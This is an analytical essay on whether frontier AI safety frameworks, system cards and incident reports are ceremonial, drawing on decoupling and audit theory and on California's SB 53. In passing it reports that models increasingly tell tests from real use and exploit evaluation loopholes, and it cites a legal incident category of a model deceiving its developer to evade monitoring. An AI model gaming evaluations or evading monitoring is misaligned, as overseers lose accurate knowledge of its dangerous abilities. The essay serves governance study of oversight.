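# Ritualized compliance and decoupling in frontier AI safety disclosures

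## What frontier AI safety disclosures are and when one becomes ceremonial

Frontier AI safety disclosures are documents in which the companies building the most capable AI models report on the severe risks those models might pose. The risks are mostly that a model could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable large cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control. Companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023, and some governments now require them. A disclosure becomes ceremonial when it satisfies outsiders but doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

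### What companies publish and file

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. Some of the push came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish a framework, and four more joined later, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

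The core of most frameworks is a set of conditional promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives a typical one: if a model can meaningfully help a novice create and use a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The promised response varies a good deal between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until safeguards caught up, and Meta promised not to release a model it rated "High". NVIDIA scored models from 1 to 5, and the score determined who had to be involved. Engineers recorded the results for models scored 1 or 2, while an independent committee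 had to approve a detailed risk assessment for models scored 5.

A framework has to serve a company's staff, its customers, the public and, increasingly, regulators, so some companies have written more than one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance framework, meaning a safety framework written to meet a legal duty and separate from the company's internal policy. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California law and as its public summary for the European Union's code of practice. On releasing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that an older document, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond the law. An outsider who wants to know what governs a release at OpenAI therefore has to read both documents, though only the newer one was written because the law requires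 it.

The second main document is the system card, also called a model card or model report. A developer publishes it with a particular model to report test results and describe safeguards. Its readers are customers, researchers, journalists and officials. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, requires a "transparency report" before or at deployment, and a system card can serve as that report. In it, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Much of the other required content is product information, such as the languages a model supports.

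Developers send incident reports to a government office after something has gone wrong, and the public does not see them. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

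Some routine reporting is private too. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, and outsiders see little of this use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats public documents such as system cards separately from periodic reports that go only to authorities.

California and the European Union already require some of these documents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff. California also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

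### Decoupling and its two kinds

Decoupling is the separation of an organization's formal policies and reports from what it actually does. The idea goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations keep gaps between their formal structures and their daily work, and gain acceptance by doing so.

Compliance can become ceremonial in two ways, as fire drills show. Suppose two office buildings must each hold an evacuation drill every three months. In one, the safety officer fills in the log each quarter, but nobody leaves their desk. In the other, the alarm rings on schedule and the officer times everyone as they walk down the back stairs, but the stairs end at a locked gate.

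The empty log is an example of policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts and displays a policy but does not carry it out. The walk to the locked gate is an example of means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does little for its goal. Bromley and Powell (2012) drew this distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They thought the usual focus on broken policies had hidden the more common and more consequential problem of policies that people follow to little effect.

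Both have counterparts in AI. A company could promise a round of testing before every release and then skip it under deadline. Or it could run every test it promised but learn little, because the tests miss the ability they are meant to detect. The second is a realistic possibility. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment.

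Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" for policies that are followed but fail because their methods are poor. They argue that the original concept concerned symbolic adoption, which is a different problem. Outsiders can deal with an ignored policy by monitoring and penalizing the organization, but a policy that is followed and still doesn't work needs technical work on its methods. The objection to the terminology is fair, and the distinction matters in practice because an inspector who checks only whether drills take place will catch the officer who invented the log but pass the building with the locked gate.

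### The counterfactual test

A disclosure is ceremonial if no decision would have been different, whatever the report had said. The findings of a coupled disclosure can change a decision, and sometimes do.

The decisions that count include whether to keep training a model, whether to use it inside the company, whether and when to release it, and what safeguards to add. Decisions by outsiders also count, such as whether a customer chooses another supplier or a regulator opens an inquiry.

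The "something else" has to be a result that the tests could plausibly have produced, such as a score a little above a threshold instead of a little below it. A report predicting certain catastrophe would stop almost any launch, so we learn nothing from imagining one.

A reassuring report is not ceremonial just because it changed nothing. Under NVIDIA's scheme, a model that scores 2 requires some paperwork and no further action. Had the same model scored 5, it would have gone to a committee with the power to withhold approval. On paper, at least, the scores are coupled to decisions, and taking no further action at 2 is what the scheme should produce when the risk is low. Whether a report is ceremonial depends on what would have followed from each possible finding.

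California allows a developer to publish a system card on the day of release, so the published card will often arrive too late to affect that release. But its findings may have reached the people in charge weeks earlier and changed their plans. It therefore makes sense to assess separately whether the findings were ceremonial inside the company and whether the published text is ceremonial for its readers. A card could be ceremonial for the public and coupled for the company, or the other way round.

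Nobody can observe a report that was never written, so any answer rests on indirect evidence. The best evidence is a case in which a worrying finding did turn up. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues say the findings prompted the safeguards. This is what coupling should look like, and it counts against the view that these documents are purely ceremonial. The evidence is limited because the announcements came from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies would have added the safeguards anyway.

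The test also has a limit, because a report can be coupled to decisions and still belong to a policy that does not work. Suppose the fire drill log in the second building showed slow times, and the manager widened the back stairs in response. The log would pass the test because it changed a decision, but everyone would still end up at the locked gate, even if they got there faster. Means–ends decoupling therefore needs a separate check of whether the thing measured has much to do with the danger.

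### True reports that change nothing

A ceremonial report can be honest, unlike the invented fire log. For example, a company might promise its partners a launch on a fixed date, run every evaluation carefully, and report the results accurately in the system card. The card is still ceremonial if, had the results been worse, the company would have reported them, perhaps with an extra paragraph about monitoring, and released the model on the same day.

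The people involved may be sincere. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence that ceremonial action generates is "in no way fraudulent", because participants commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They also noted that an organization can report accurately on the wrong thing. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. A hospital's count of treatments could be accurate and still give its managers no reason to change anything.

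False reports can also be tightly coupled to decisions. If a fabricated pass gets a model released, the report has changed a decision, for the worse. Accuracy and coupling are separate properties, and a rule that secures one does not secure the other. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. That ban covers a fabricated log but mostly does not cover an accurate model card for a model whose launch date was already fixed.

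California's law might catch one kind of ceremonial disclosure. It requires each framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy". If a framework promised such a review and nobody in charge ever looked at the assessment, the company would have broken its own rules, and any claim to have followed them would be false. A committee that reviews every assessment and approves every model is much harder to fault, because a company can review a finding without being willing to act on it.

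Readers can also wrongly assume that a company with a thin framework is careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares the published documents, cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with many. The number of commitments in a framework is therefore poor evidence of how careful the company is.

### Why this matters when nobody approves the document

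Under a licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, an official reads the safety report and can refuse permission. The procedure therefore ties the report to a decision, however well or badly the official does the job. In California, New York and the European Union, by contrast, no official has to approve a frontier AI framework or system card before a model goes on sale. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the California bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures"; developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release,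 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

If no official approval depends on a disclosure, it can affect safety only through someone else's decision, such as when a manager delays a launch, a prosecutor brings a case, or a customer leaves. If none of them would have acted differently without it, the disclosure has used some staff time and produced some trust. Trust was one of the California legislators' aims. They wrote in their findings that access to information about what frontier models can do would benefit public trust in AI, and acknowledged that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A ceremonial report can raise trust even when the developer has not taken that care, leaving the public more confident than it has reason to be.

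Haack and Schoeneborn point to a more hopeful view of empty promises in research on corporate responsibility. Companies that commit themselves publicly become "morally entrapped" because critics can hold them to their words, and they gradually change their practices to match. On this account, a framework that is ceremonial in its first year might be coupled to practice by its third. That could well happen with AI companies, but it depends on critics being able to find out whether a company kept its word. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist.

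California's duty to comply is meant to bind companies to their published frameworks, but its effect depends on what each company chose to write. The state's attorney general has something definite to enforce if a company promised to halt development at a stated threshold, but very little if it promised only to consider appropriate measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists discretionary language among the patterns it found in the published documents.

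## Why organizations separate their formal reports from their work

The usual explanation for decoupling came from research on American schools. In the mid-1970s, a group of sociologists and psychologists was trying to understand why public school reforms changed so little (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*). Districts adopted new standards and procedures, but teachers went on teaching much as before. Meyer and Rowan turned this observation into a general theory of organizations in a 1977 paper, which contains no new data and ends with hypotheses for others to test.

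### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The theory starts with "myths", which are rules about the proper way to run an organization that people accept without checking whether they work. For instance, a large company should have a personnel department, and a factory should have safety rules. A myth may well be true. Laws, courts, professional bodies and public opinion support these rules, so a manager can't easily ignore them.

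An organization that has the expected departments and procedures finds it easier to borrow money, attract staff and win contracts, and it has a defence when something goes wrong. Meyer and Rowan give the example of companies that hire economists to produce forecasts. Although "no one may read, understand, or believe them", the forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. No Smoking signs protect a company from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. An organization can therefore survive by conforming to these expectations, even if it does its work badly.

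The rules often conflict with the work because they are general and the work varies from case to case. A curriculum that the government requires may not suit the pupils in a particular class, and a bus company has to run its required routes even when hardly anyone rides them. The rules also come from different places and contradict one another. An AI developer would face this problem if it had promised careful testing to regulators and a fast release schedule to investors.

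Meyer and Rowan consider several alternatives to separating formal structure from work and find a problem with each. An organization that refused to follow the rules would lose the support that comes with them. If it followed them rigidly and shut out the outside world, people would soon notice that it couldn't cope. Admitting that its official structure doesn't fit its work would destroy the structure's value, and promising reform would concede that the present arrangements are no good. Enforcing the rules strictly also causes trouble, because close alignment between structure and work "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

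Organizations can avoid all of these problems by loosening the link between their rules and their work. The formal policy stays in place, and staff do the job as they think best.

### How the link stays loose

Much of this separation comes from delegating work to professionals. A school, for example, hires certified teachers and relies on their certificates instead of observing their lessons. Managers who never see the work cannot discover that it departs from policy.

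Organizations also keep their goals vague, or define them as activities instead of results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Schools produce students, not learning." Data on results tend to disappear, as when schools play down measures of achievement and public services avoid data about their effectiveness. This spares them embarrassment when results are poor. Organizations still allow inspections, since refusing them would look bad, but the inspections become ceremonial. For example, an inspector might check that every teacher holds a certificate but not whether the pupils can read.

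The separation between formal reports and actual work would not last if people kept asking awkward questions. Staff and managers assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, and they politely overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan expected displays of confidence and high morale to be most elaborate in organizations that had taken most of their structure from outside rules. They regarded these displays as sincere and took no position on whether the arrangement was good or bad for society.

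Meyer and Rowan argue that outsiders help organizations keep their formal reports separate from their work. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value. Inspecting an organization implies that somebody there may be incompetent or dishonest, and a bad result leaves the inspector with a problem to solve. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the US government mostly evaluated social programs that state, local or private bodies helped to run, and showed little interest in evaluating those it controlled completely.

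Some officials may not want their own policies carried out. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that people who promote a management practice sometimes expect organizations to adopt it only for show, and trust them to understand this without being told. If so, a regulator and a company could both be content with an empty report. Such an understanding is hard to document because it is deliberately left unstated.

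### Where outputs are hard to judge

Meyer and Rowan expected this behavior to vary with how easily outsiders can evaluate what an organization produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, so a car company has to monitor production closely. It is much harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. The work of schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units is harder to evaluate, so their success depends more on confidence than on measured performance.

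A frontier AI company seems to do both work that is easy to evaluate and work that is hard to evaluate. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but has no good way to tell whether its chance of contributing to a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, because in either case no catastrophe will probably occur. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning suggests that such a company will manage its product tightly and be most tempted by ceremony in its reports on severe risk.

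An organization's place on this scale can change. Meyer and Rowan thought that American schools had moved from teaching specific skills, which outsiders judged strictly, to providing a vaguer service, which outsiders judged by certification. Organizations can help to blur what counts as a good result, which weakens other people's right to inspect them. Presumably better measurement could have the opposite effect.

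### Pay plans and buybacks that companies never carried out

Testing the theory is difficult because researchers must observe both what many organizations promise and what they do. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a setting where public records showed both. In the 1980s, investors worried that chief executives were running companies for their own benefit, so they pressed for long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. Chief executives had reason to dislike the plans, which put their pay at risk.

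*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) followed 408 large and medium-sized American companies and found 197 new incentive plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. For 102 of these plans (52%), the company announced no awards. The unused plans were not just slow to start, because every company that did use its plan made the first awards at the time of adoption.

Investors rewarded both groups about equally. The table shows how far share returns exceeded what the researchers expected, given how similar companies' shares moved.

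| Plans | Two days up to the announcement | From five days before to about a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 1.85% | 1.59% |
| Never used | 2.13% | 1.96% |
| Never used, with a statement that the plan served shareholders | 2.83% | 2.53% |
| Never used, without that statement | 1.37% | 0.91% |

How a company explained its plan made more difference than whether it granted awards under it. Companies that described an unused plan as a way of tying the chief executive's interests to those of shareholders gained about twice as much in the first two days as those that left the explanation out. The year-long figures are less reliable, because many other things affect a company over a year, but they show no sign that investors noticed the plans were unused.

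The unused plans also seem to have protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board that was supposed to supervise him, a change much harder to fake than adopting a plan. By the study's estimates, in the three years after a company adopted a plan it never used, its odds of separating the two jobs were less than half what they would have been without a plan.

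This result is awkward for Meyer and Rowan because the practice was easy to check. Companies normally announced a plan and its first awards in the same mailing to shareholders, so a careful reader could have seen that there were no awards. Decoupling can evidently occur even when an output is easy to judge. It may be enough that nobody checks, or that checking brings no benefit. An investor who noticed the missing awards would still have had to guess how other investors would react, and they had responded well to earlier announcements.

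Westphal and Zajac (2001) made this last point in a second large study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, which examined share buybacks. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and leaves managers with less to spend. Buybacks quickly became fashionable. Westphal and Zajac counted 544 buyback plans at 412 companies between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, the companies had left 57% of the shares covered by their earlier plans unbought. In a typical year with a plan open, a company bought 9% of the shares still available under it.

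Those figures alone don't prove that the plans were for show, because a buyback plan sets no dates and doesn't oblige the company to buy anything, and a sensible manager might wait for a better price. The better evidence comes from which companies bought less. Their chief executives tended to have more power over the board, for example because they also chaired it or had been in the job when most of the directors arrived. These companies also tended to share directors with others that had failed to carry out buybacks or pay plans, and to have left their own pay plans unused. These connections and past habits mattered more where the chief executive was powerful, which suggests that managers were learning a technique from each other and using it when they could. Lack of money doesn't explain the pattern, since companies with more cash coming in bought slightly less.

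Some of these effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power went with a drop of only about 0.4 percentage points in the share bought each year, which averaged 9 percent. Board connections mattered more, since a company would buy about 2 points less if the other companies its directors served had bought none of their promised shares than if they had bought all of them.

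The pay plans also show how a practice can lose its substance as it spreads. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that later adopters were less likely than early ones to use their plans and more likely to adopt them for appearances. Unused plans were most common at companies with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. This fits Meyer and Rowan's first step, in which adopting a practice that has become accepted brings approval even to organizations that have no use for it. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes a similar change in research by the same two scholars. The market's reaction to buyback announcements went from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice shifted.

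In Westphal and Zajac's studies, decoupling mostly helped the chief executive, sometimes at the expense of shareholders. This revises an important part of Meyer and Rowan's theory, which described decoupling as something that helps an organization survive.

### Promises in place of action, and symbols that become law

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organizations facing conflicting demands can use talk, decisions, and actions to satisfy different audiences. A city council might speak in favor of clean air to please one group, vote for a traffic plan to please another, and build the road that a third group wanted. Brunsson called this organized hypocrisy, but he did not mean it purely as an insult, because an organization cannot act on all of its demands when they are incompatible.

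Meyer and Rowan treat a promise and the matching practice as more or less independent, whereas Brunsson holds that a promise can make the practice less likely, because it satisfies the people who were demanding action. For example, companies that had announced one of the pay plans faced less pressure to reform their boards. If Brunsson is right, a strong public commitment to safety is weak evidence of safe practice, and might sometimes count slightly against it.

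Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how courts respond to formal compliance structures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but barely specified what employers had to do to comply. Companies responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from company to company, recommending them as protection against lawsuits. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a large sample of federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the presence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

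In 1998 the US Supreme Court made part of this reasoning law. It allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Companies had devised these procedures in response to a vague law, and the courts gradually accepted them as the right response. The organizations therefore largely wrote the rules they followed, whereas in Meyer and Rowan's theory the rules come from society.

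Something similar could happen under California's frontier AI law, because it lets developers decide most of what their frameworks promise. If judges defer to companies' own practices, as Edelman described, they could come to regard whatever most companies have written as reasonable care. Ceremonial frameworks would then lower the legal standard for all developers as well as mislead the public.

### When nobody is hiding anything

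In all of these accounts, someone has a reason to keep the report and the work apart. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, offered an explanation in which no one has to have such a reason. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialization keeps any part of an organization from seeing the whole, even when no one is hiding anything. Engineers understand their own component but not the one next to it. Each level of management condenses what it hears for the level above, so a page of doubts becomes a line in a summary and then a ticked box. Regulators depend on the organization for their information, so they miss what it misses.

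A company could publish a safety report that has little to do with its decisions even if everyone involved wanted the two to match. For example, the people who ran the tests might know that a result was shaky, while the executives who approved the release saw only that the model had passed.

The two explanations partly overlap. Both include delegation to specialists, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe decoupling in its original form as a conscious disconnect, a stronger claim than Meyer and Rowan's remarks about good faith seem to require. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on conscious decisions to explain why organizations adopt the same practice in different ways. Some people may never think about whether they are carrying out a policy.

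We would expect different things under each explanation. If a company is decoupling to win approval, the gap between its reports and its work should be widest where outsiders reward it for the reports and where acting on them would hurt someone powerful. Senior people should know about the gap or avoid finding out. Their private documents should be franker than the public ones, and better information should have little effect on their decisions. If structural secrecy is the cause, the gap should appear even in documents no outsider will ever read, and it should grow with the number of teams and layers between the testers and the people who decide. Senior people should be surprised to learn what the testers knew, and they should often change their minds.

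Westphal and Zajac's evidence favours the first explanation in their own setting. A chief executive knows whether he has received an award under his own pay plan, and structural secrecy would not obviously depend on his power over the board. But the results of a dangerous-capability test pass through many more hands than a pay plan does, so the same motive may not explain every gap between a safety report and a release. The way AI companies word and revise their frameworks gives some evidence about what does.

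The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Penalties give a company a reason to close a gap it knows about, but they do much less about a gap that nobody inside the company can see. They could make that gap worse if they discouraged staff from putting doubts in writing.

### When ceremonies become real

Policies that begin as empty formalities sometimes change practice later. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson's summary of Edelman's 1992 study, employment equity laws changed companies' formal structures first and their practices later, even though the companies had a large say in what compliance meant. Researchers call this recoupling, and several have observed it closely.

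In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting procedure to satisfy outsiders, while its senior officials continued to distribute money by their own judgment. To keep up appearances, it hired people who knew how to run the procedure. The new staff believed in what they had been trained to do. As their numbers and influence grew and the old officials left, the agency began to budget the way it had claimed to.

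For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett observed an urban elementary school where accountability had been official policy for years, but teachers had run their classrooms largely as they liked. A new principal with a mandate to enforce the policy began monitoring their work. The teachers no longer knew what others expected of them. They described the result as turmoil, and some organized against her. Hallett's study suggests that Meyer and Rowan were right about one benefit of decoupling, that it prevents conflict.

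A third case shows that a ceremonial measure can begin to direct an organization's work by accident. Ramoglou and colleagues followed an international development charity that worked on energy, water and poverty in Asia. Donors had begun to worry about how charities spent their money, so the head office in Britain introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people each project had helped. The Asian office took the count seriously and soon began choosing projects to raise it. Staff repeated old projects to add a few thousand beneficiaries, and gave up much of the experimental work they had been good at. They avoided advocacy, because its beneficiaries are hard to count and its effects arrive too late. The charity built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers that the books showed a success, but "for us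 it's a failure".

The office moved from policy–practice decoupling to means–ends decoupling, since it carried out the policy but lost sight of its purpose. Ramoglou and colleagues think that such accidents happen when the people who receive a policy lack the background to recognize that it is only for show. They advise policymakers to say openly which practices they expect organizations to adopt only symbolically. They limit this advice to auditing and accounting practices, and exclude commitments that rest on ethical principles. Safety testing falls awkwardly between the two, because it quantifies something people have a moral reason to care about.

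In each case, someone who took the document literally had gained control over the work. At the agency, believers in the procedure rose through the ranks as sceptics left. The school's principal had authority over the teachers and was backed by outside pressure. In the charity, an office far from headquarters controlled its own projects and didn't treat the new count as a formality. A company that hires safety researchers to write its framework may be creating similar conditions, but Tilcsik's mechanism can operate only if those researchers stay and gain some say over releases.

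These cases each involve a single organization, and researchers wrote about them because ceremonial compliance had become real practice, so they don't show how often this happens. By contrast, in Westphal and Zajac's study of pay plans, none of the companies that failed to use their plans at the start were found to have begun using them later.

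## How checking can displace the goal it serves

When an organization ignores its own policies, the usual remedy is to send somebody to check. In a 1994 essay and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that checking creates its own problems because organizations adapt to it. They may learn to satisfy the checker while carrying on as before, or they may change their work until it consists mostly of things a checker can verify.

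### Why auditing spread

In the most familiar kind of audit, an independent accountant checks the accounts that a company's managers give its shareholders, who own the company but don't run it and can't examine its books themselves. Power argued that this arrangement had spread far beyond finance since the 1980s. People in Britain now spoke of medical, environmental, quality and data audits.

His explanation was mainly political. British reformers in the 1980s gave public bodies more freedom to run themselves, but central government still wanted control over them. Audits let a ministry stop giving detailed instructions and instead require each body to account for its performance. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that auditing fitted the ideals of the time, such as transparency and efficiency, and that professional firms found new services to sell.

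Power also thought that auditing could spread without working very well. The public often expects an audit to catch fraud or warn of a collapse, while auditors promise much less. In his view, this misunderstanding suits both auditors and regulators, since auditors can charge for the assurance people imagine they are getting and regulators appear to be in control. Maltby (2007) quotes Power's conclusion that being audited brings legitimacy "regardless of the operational substance of audit" in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a hostile reading of the 1994 essay.

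### From checking the work to checking the controls

The auditor of a small shop can compare every entry in the books with a receipt. Doing this for a large company would cost too much, so auditors take samples and look at the company's own procedures for catching mistakes. For instance, they check who has to approve a payment and whether that person signed. If these procedures look sound, the auditors rely on them.

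Power saw this "systems audit" becoming the general pattern. On this model, an auditor of surgical quality would ask whether the hospital has a committee that reviews deaths after surgery, and ask to see its minutes, rather than observe operations. This is inexpensive and requires little knowledge of surgery, but the minutes might show only that the committee met.

A systems audit also requires the organization to have a system to show, so managers write procedures, set targets and keep records that they might not otherwise need. Power called this making the work auditable. Work is auditable when it is arranged so that an outsider can check it, which is different from being safe or effective. Immaculate paperwork, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hospital ward to be safe and effective.

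Power gives the example of British universities, which already reported on the quality of their research and teaching when they also had to start reporting on the social and economic impact of their research. A department can easily document its advice to a government inquiry, but it will have more trouble documenting an idea that slowly changes how other scholars think. A sensible head of department might therefore begin to favor research that leads to such advice.

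### Two ways an audit can fail

An organization can keep audits separate from its work by appointing compliance officers and an audit committee to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as usual. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes Power, who called the creation of such units a "prima facie sign of decoupling", and notes that this differs from ignoring a policy because the audits do take place. The sign is weak, because an organization that takes audits seriously also needs someone to arrange them.

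An audit can also reshape the work around what auditors can verify, which Power called colonization. The development charity that built toilets to raise its count of beneficiaries is a clear case. Staff at a colonized organization may sincerely come to think of the measured activity as their job.

Either failure could occur at an AI company. If the audit stays separate from the work, a compliance team runs the tests and writes the system card while product managers set the release date without consulting it. If the audit colonizes the work, researchers who might have looked for unfamiliar dangers spend their time refining the tests that the framework lists. An inspector would probably prefer the second company, because everyone there could explain the procedure, but the first may still have researchers looking for dangers the framework omits.

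### When carrying out a policy achieves little

Colonization is one form of what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does little for its goal. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* traces the rise of this decoupling to growing demands for accountability and transparency. As outsiders look more closely, ignoring an adopted policy becomes riskier, so the organization carries it out, but the scrutiny does not make the policy effective.

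They still expect organizations to leave policies unimplemented when they lack the will or capacity to carry them out. Means–ends decoupling becomes likely when outsiders insist on monitoring and evaluation but nobody can see clearly how the work leads to results. Charities are often in this position. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often required a plan as a condition of support. Some charities had made planning a routine, but Bromley and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the spread of such business methods has reduced social problems.

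Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to have three main consequences. Organizations grow more complicated, because they need people to monitor each new thing. They are always reforming, presumably because an organization that can't tell whether a policy works has no obvious point at which to stop adjusting it. And they often divert money and attention from their core goals. This diversion is the most worrying consequence for AI safety, because few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and useless tests take up time they could spend on better ones.

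### Strict rules in opaque fields

If means–ends decoupling were only a matter of badly chosen policies, a regulator could enforce the rules strictly and improve them over time. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, thinks the problem goes deeper. He argues that the measures that make people follow a rule can themselves defeat its purpose. (This was the paper to which Haack and Schoeneborn were replying when they objected to the wider use of "decoupling".)

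Wijen studies voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on coffee, timber and fish. He calls a field opaque when outsiders struggle to see what organizations do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. In such a field, a producer can cheat without much fear of discovery, and even an honest one may not know how to comply. The bodies that run the standards respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong rewards and penalties, and training in approved methods, which help to secure compliance.

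But rules can also get in the way of the goal. A rule aimed at one cause of a problem may make another cause worse. A required method that suits one region may be wrong for the next, and a producer who thinks of a better one isn't allowed to try it.

Wijen's main example is Fairtrade's ban on child labor, a clear rule that an inspector can check. In a very poor area, though, the ban may take away income a family needs to send its children to school, as many small farmers told critics of the scheme. Wijen suggests that limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling might do more for the children, but compliance would be much harder to check.

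Wijen's argument is theoretical, and he ends each stage with a proposition for others to test. His evidence on child labor consists of reports from some farmers, without any measurement of changes in school attendance. He also doesn't think strictness always backfires. In athletics, a fairly transparent field, strict drug tests needn't undermine fair play. Even in opaque fields, he thinks standard-setters can reduce the conflict by studying side effects before they write a rule, selecting and training members who share the goal, and adding local rules to a universal core.

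Frontier AI seems at least as opaque as coffee farming. Much of the work happens inside companies, nobody knows exactly which abilities would lead to which harms, and catastrophes are too rare to count. If a legislature named the required tests, inspectors could enforce the rule, but the tests might be out of date by the next generation of models. If it asked only for "appropriate" tests, a company could choose almost any test.

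California holds large developers to their own published promises. This avoids a uniform rule that would become outdated, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer promises that staff are certain to keep. A company can be confident of keeping a promise to run four specific evaluations before release, but if it promises to establish whether the model could help a novice build a weapon, it might try hard and still fail. A duty to comply could therefore push frameworks toward lists of activities, even though people want to know how dangerous the models are.

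### A company that runs every test on its list

Suppose a company's framework sets a capability threshold at the point where a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The framework requires the company to test for this before every release with a 400-question multiple-choice exam on laboratory biology. A score of 80% or more triggers stronger safeguards.

The model scores 71% three weeks before the planned launch. The system card gives the score, the date and the number of questions. An outside auditor confirms all of it and finds that the right people signed the form. The company has kept every promise in its framework.

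The danger depends on whether an untrained person would get further in a laboratory with the model's help, which the exam doesn't measure. Much of laboratory work is noticing that something has gone wrong and guessing why. A model might be good at talking a beginner through this and still miss a fair number of exam questions, or it might reproduce the textbook accurately and be no use to a beginner. The company may also have tested the model without tools and then released it with a search engine and other tools.

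The company learns little when a model passes a weak test. Suppose its staff think there is a 10% chance that the model has reached the threshold. A good test might flag 90% of the models that have reached the threshold and only 10% of those that haven't. If that test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the exam flags 50% of the models that have reached the threshold and 40% of those that haven't, passing it lowers the chance only to about 8.5%.

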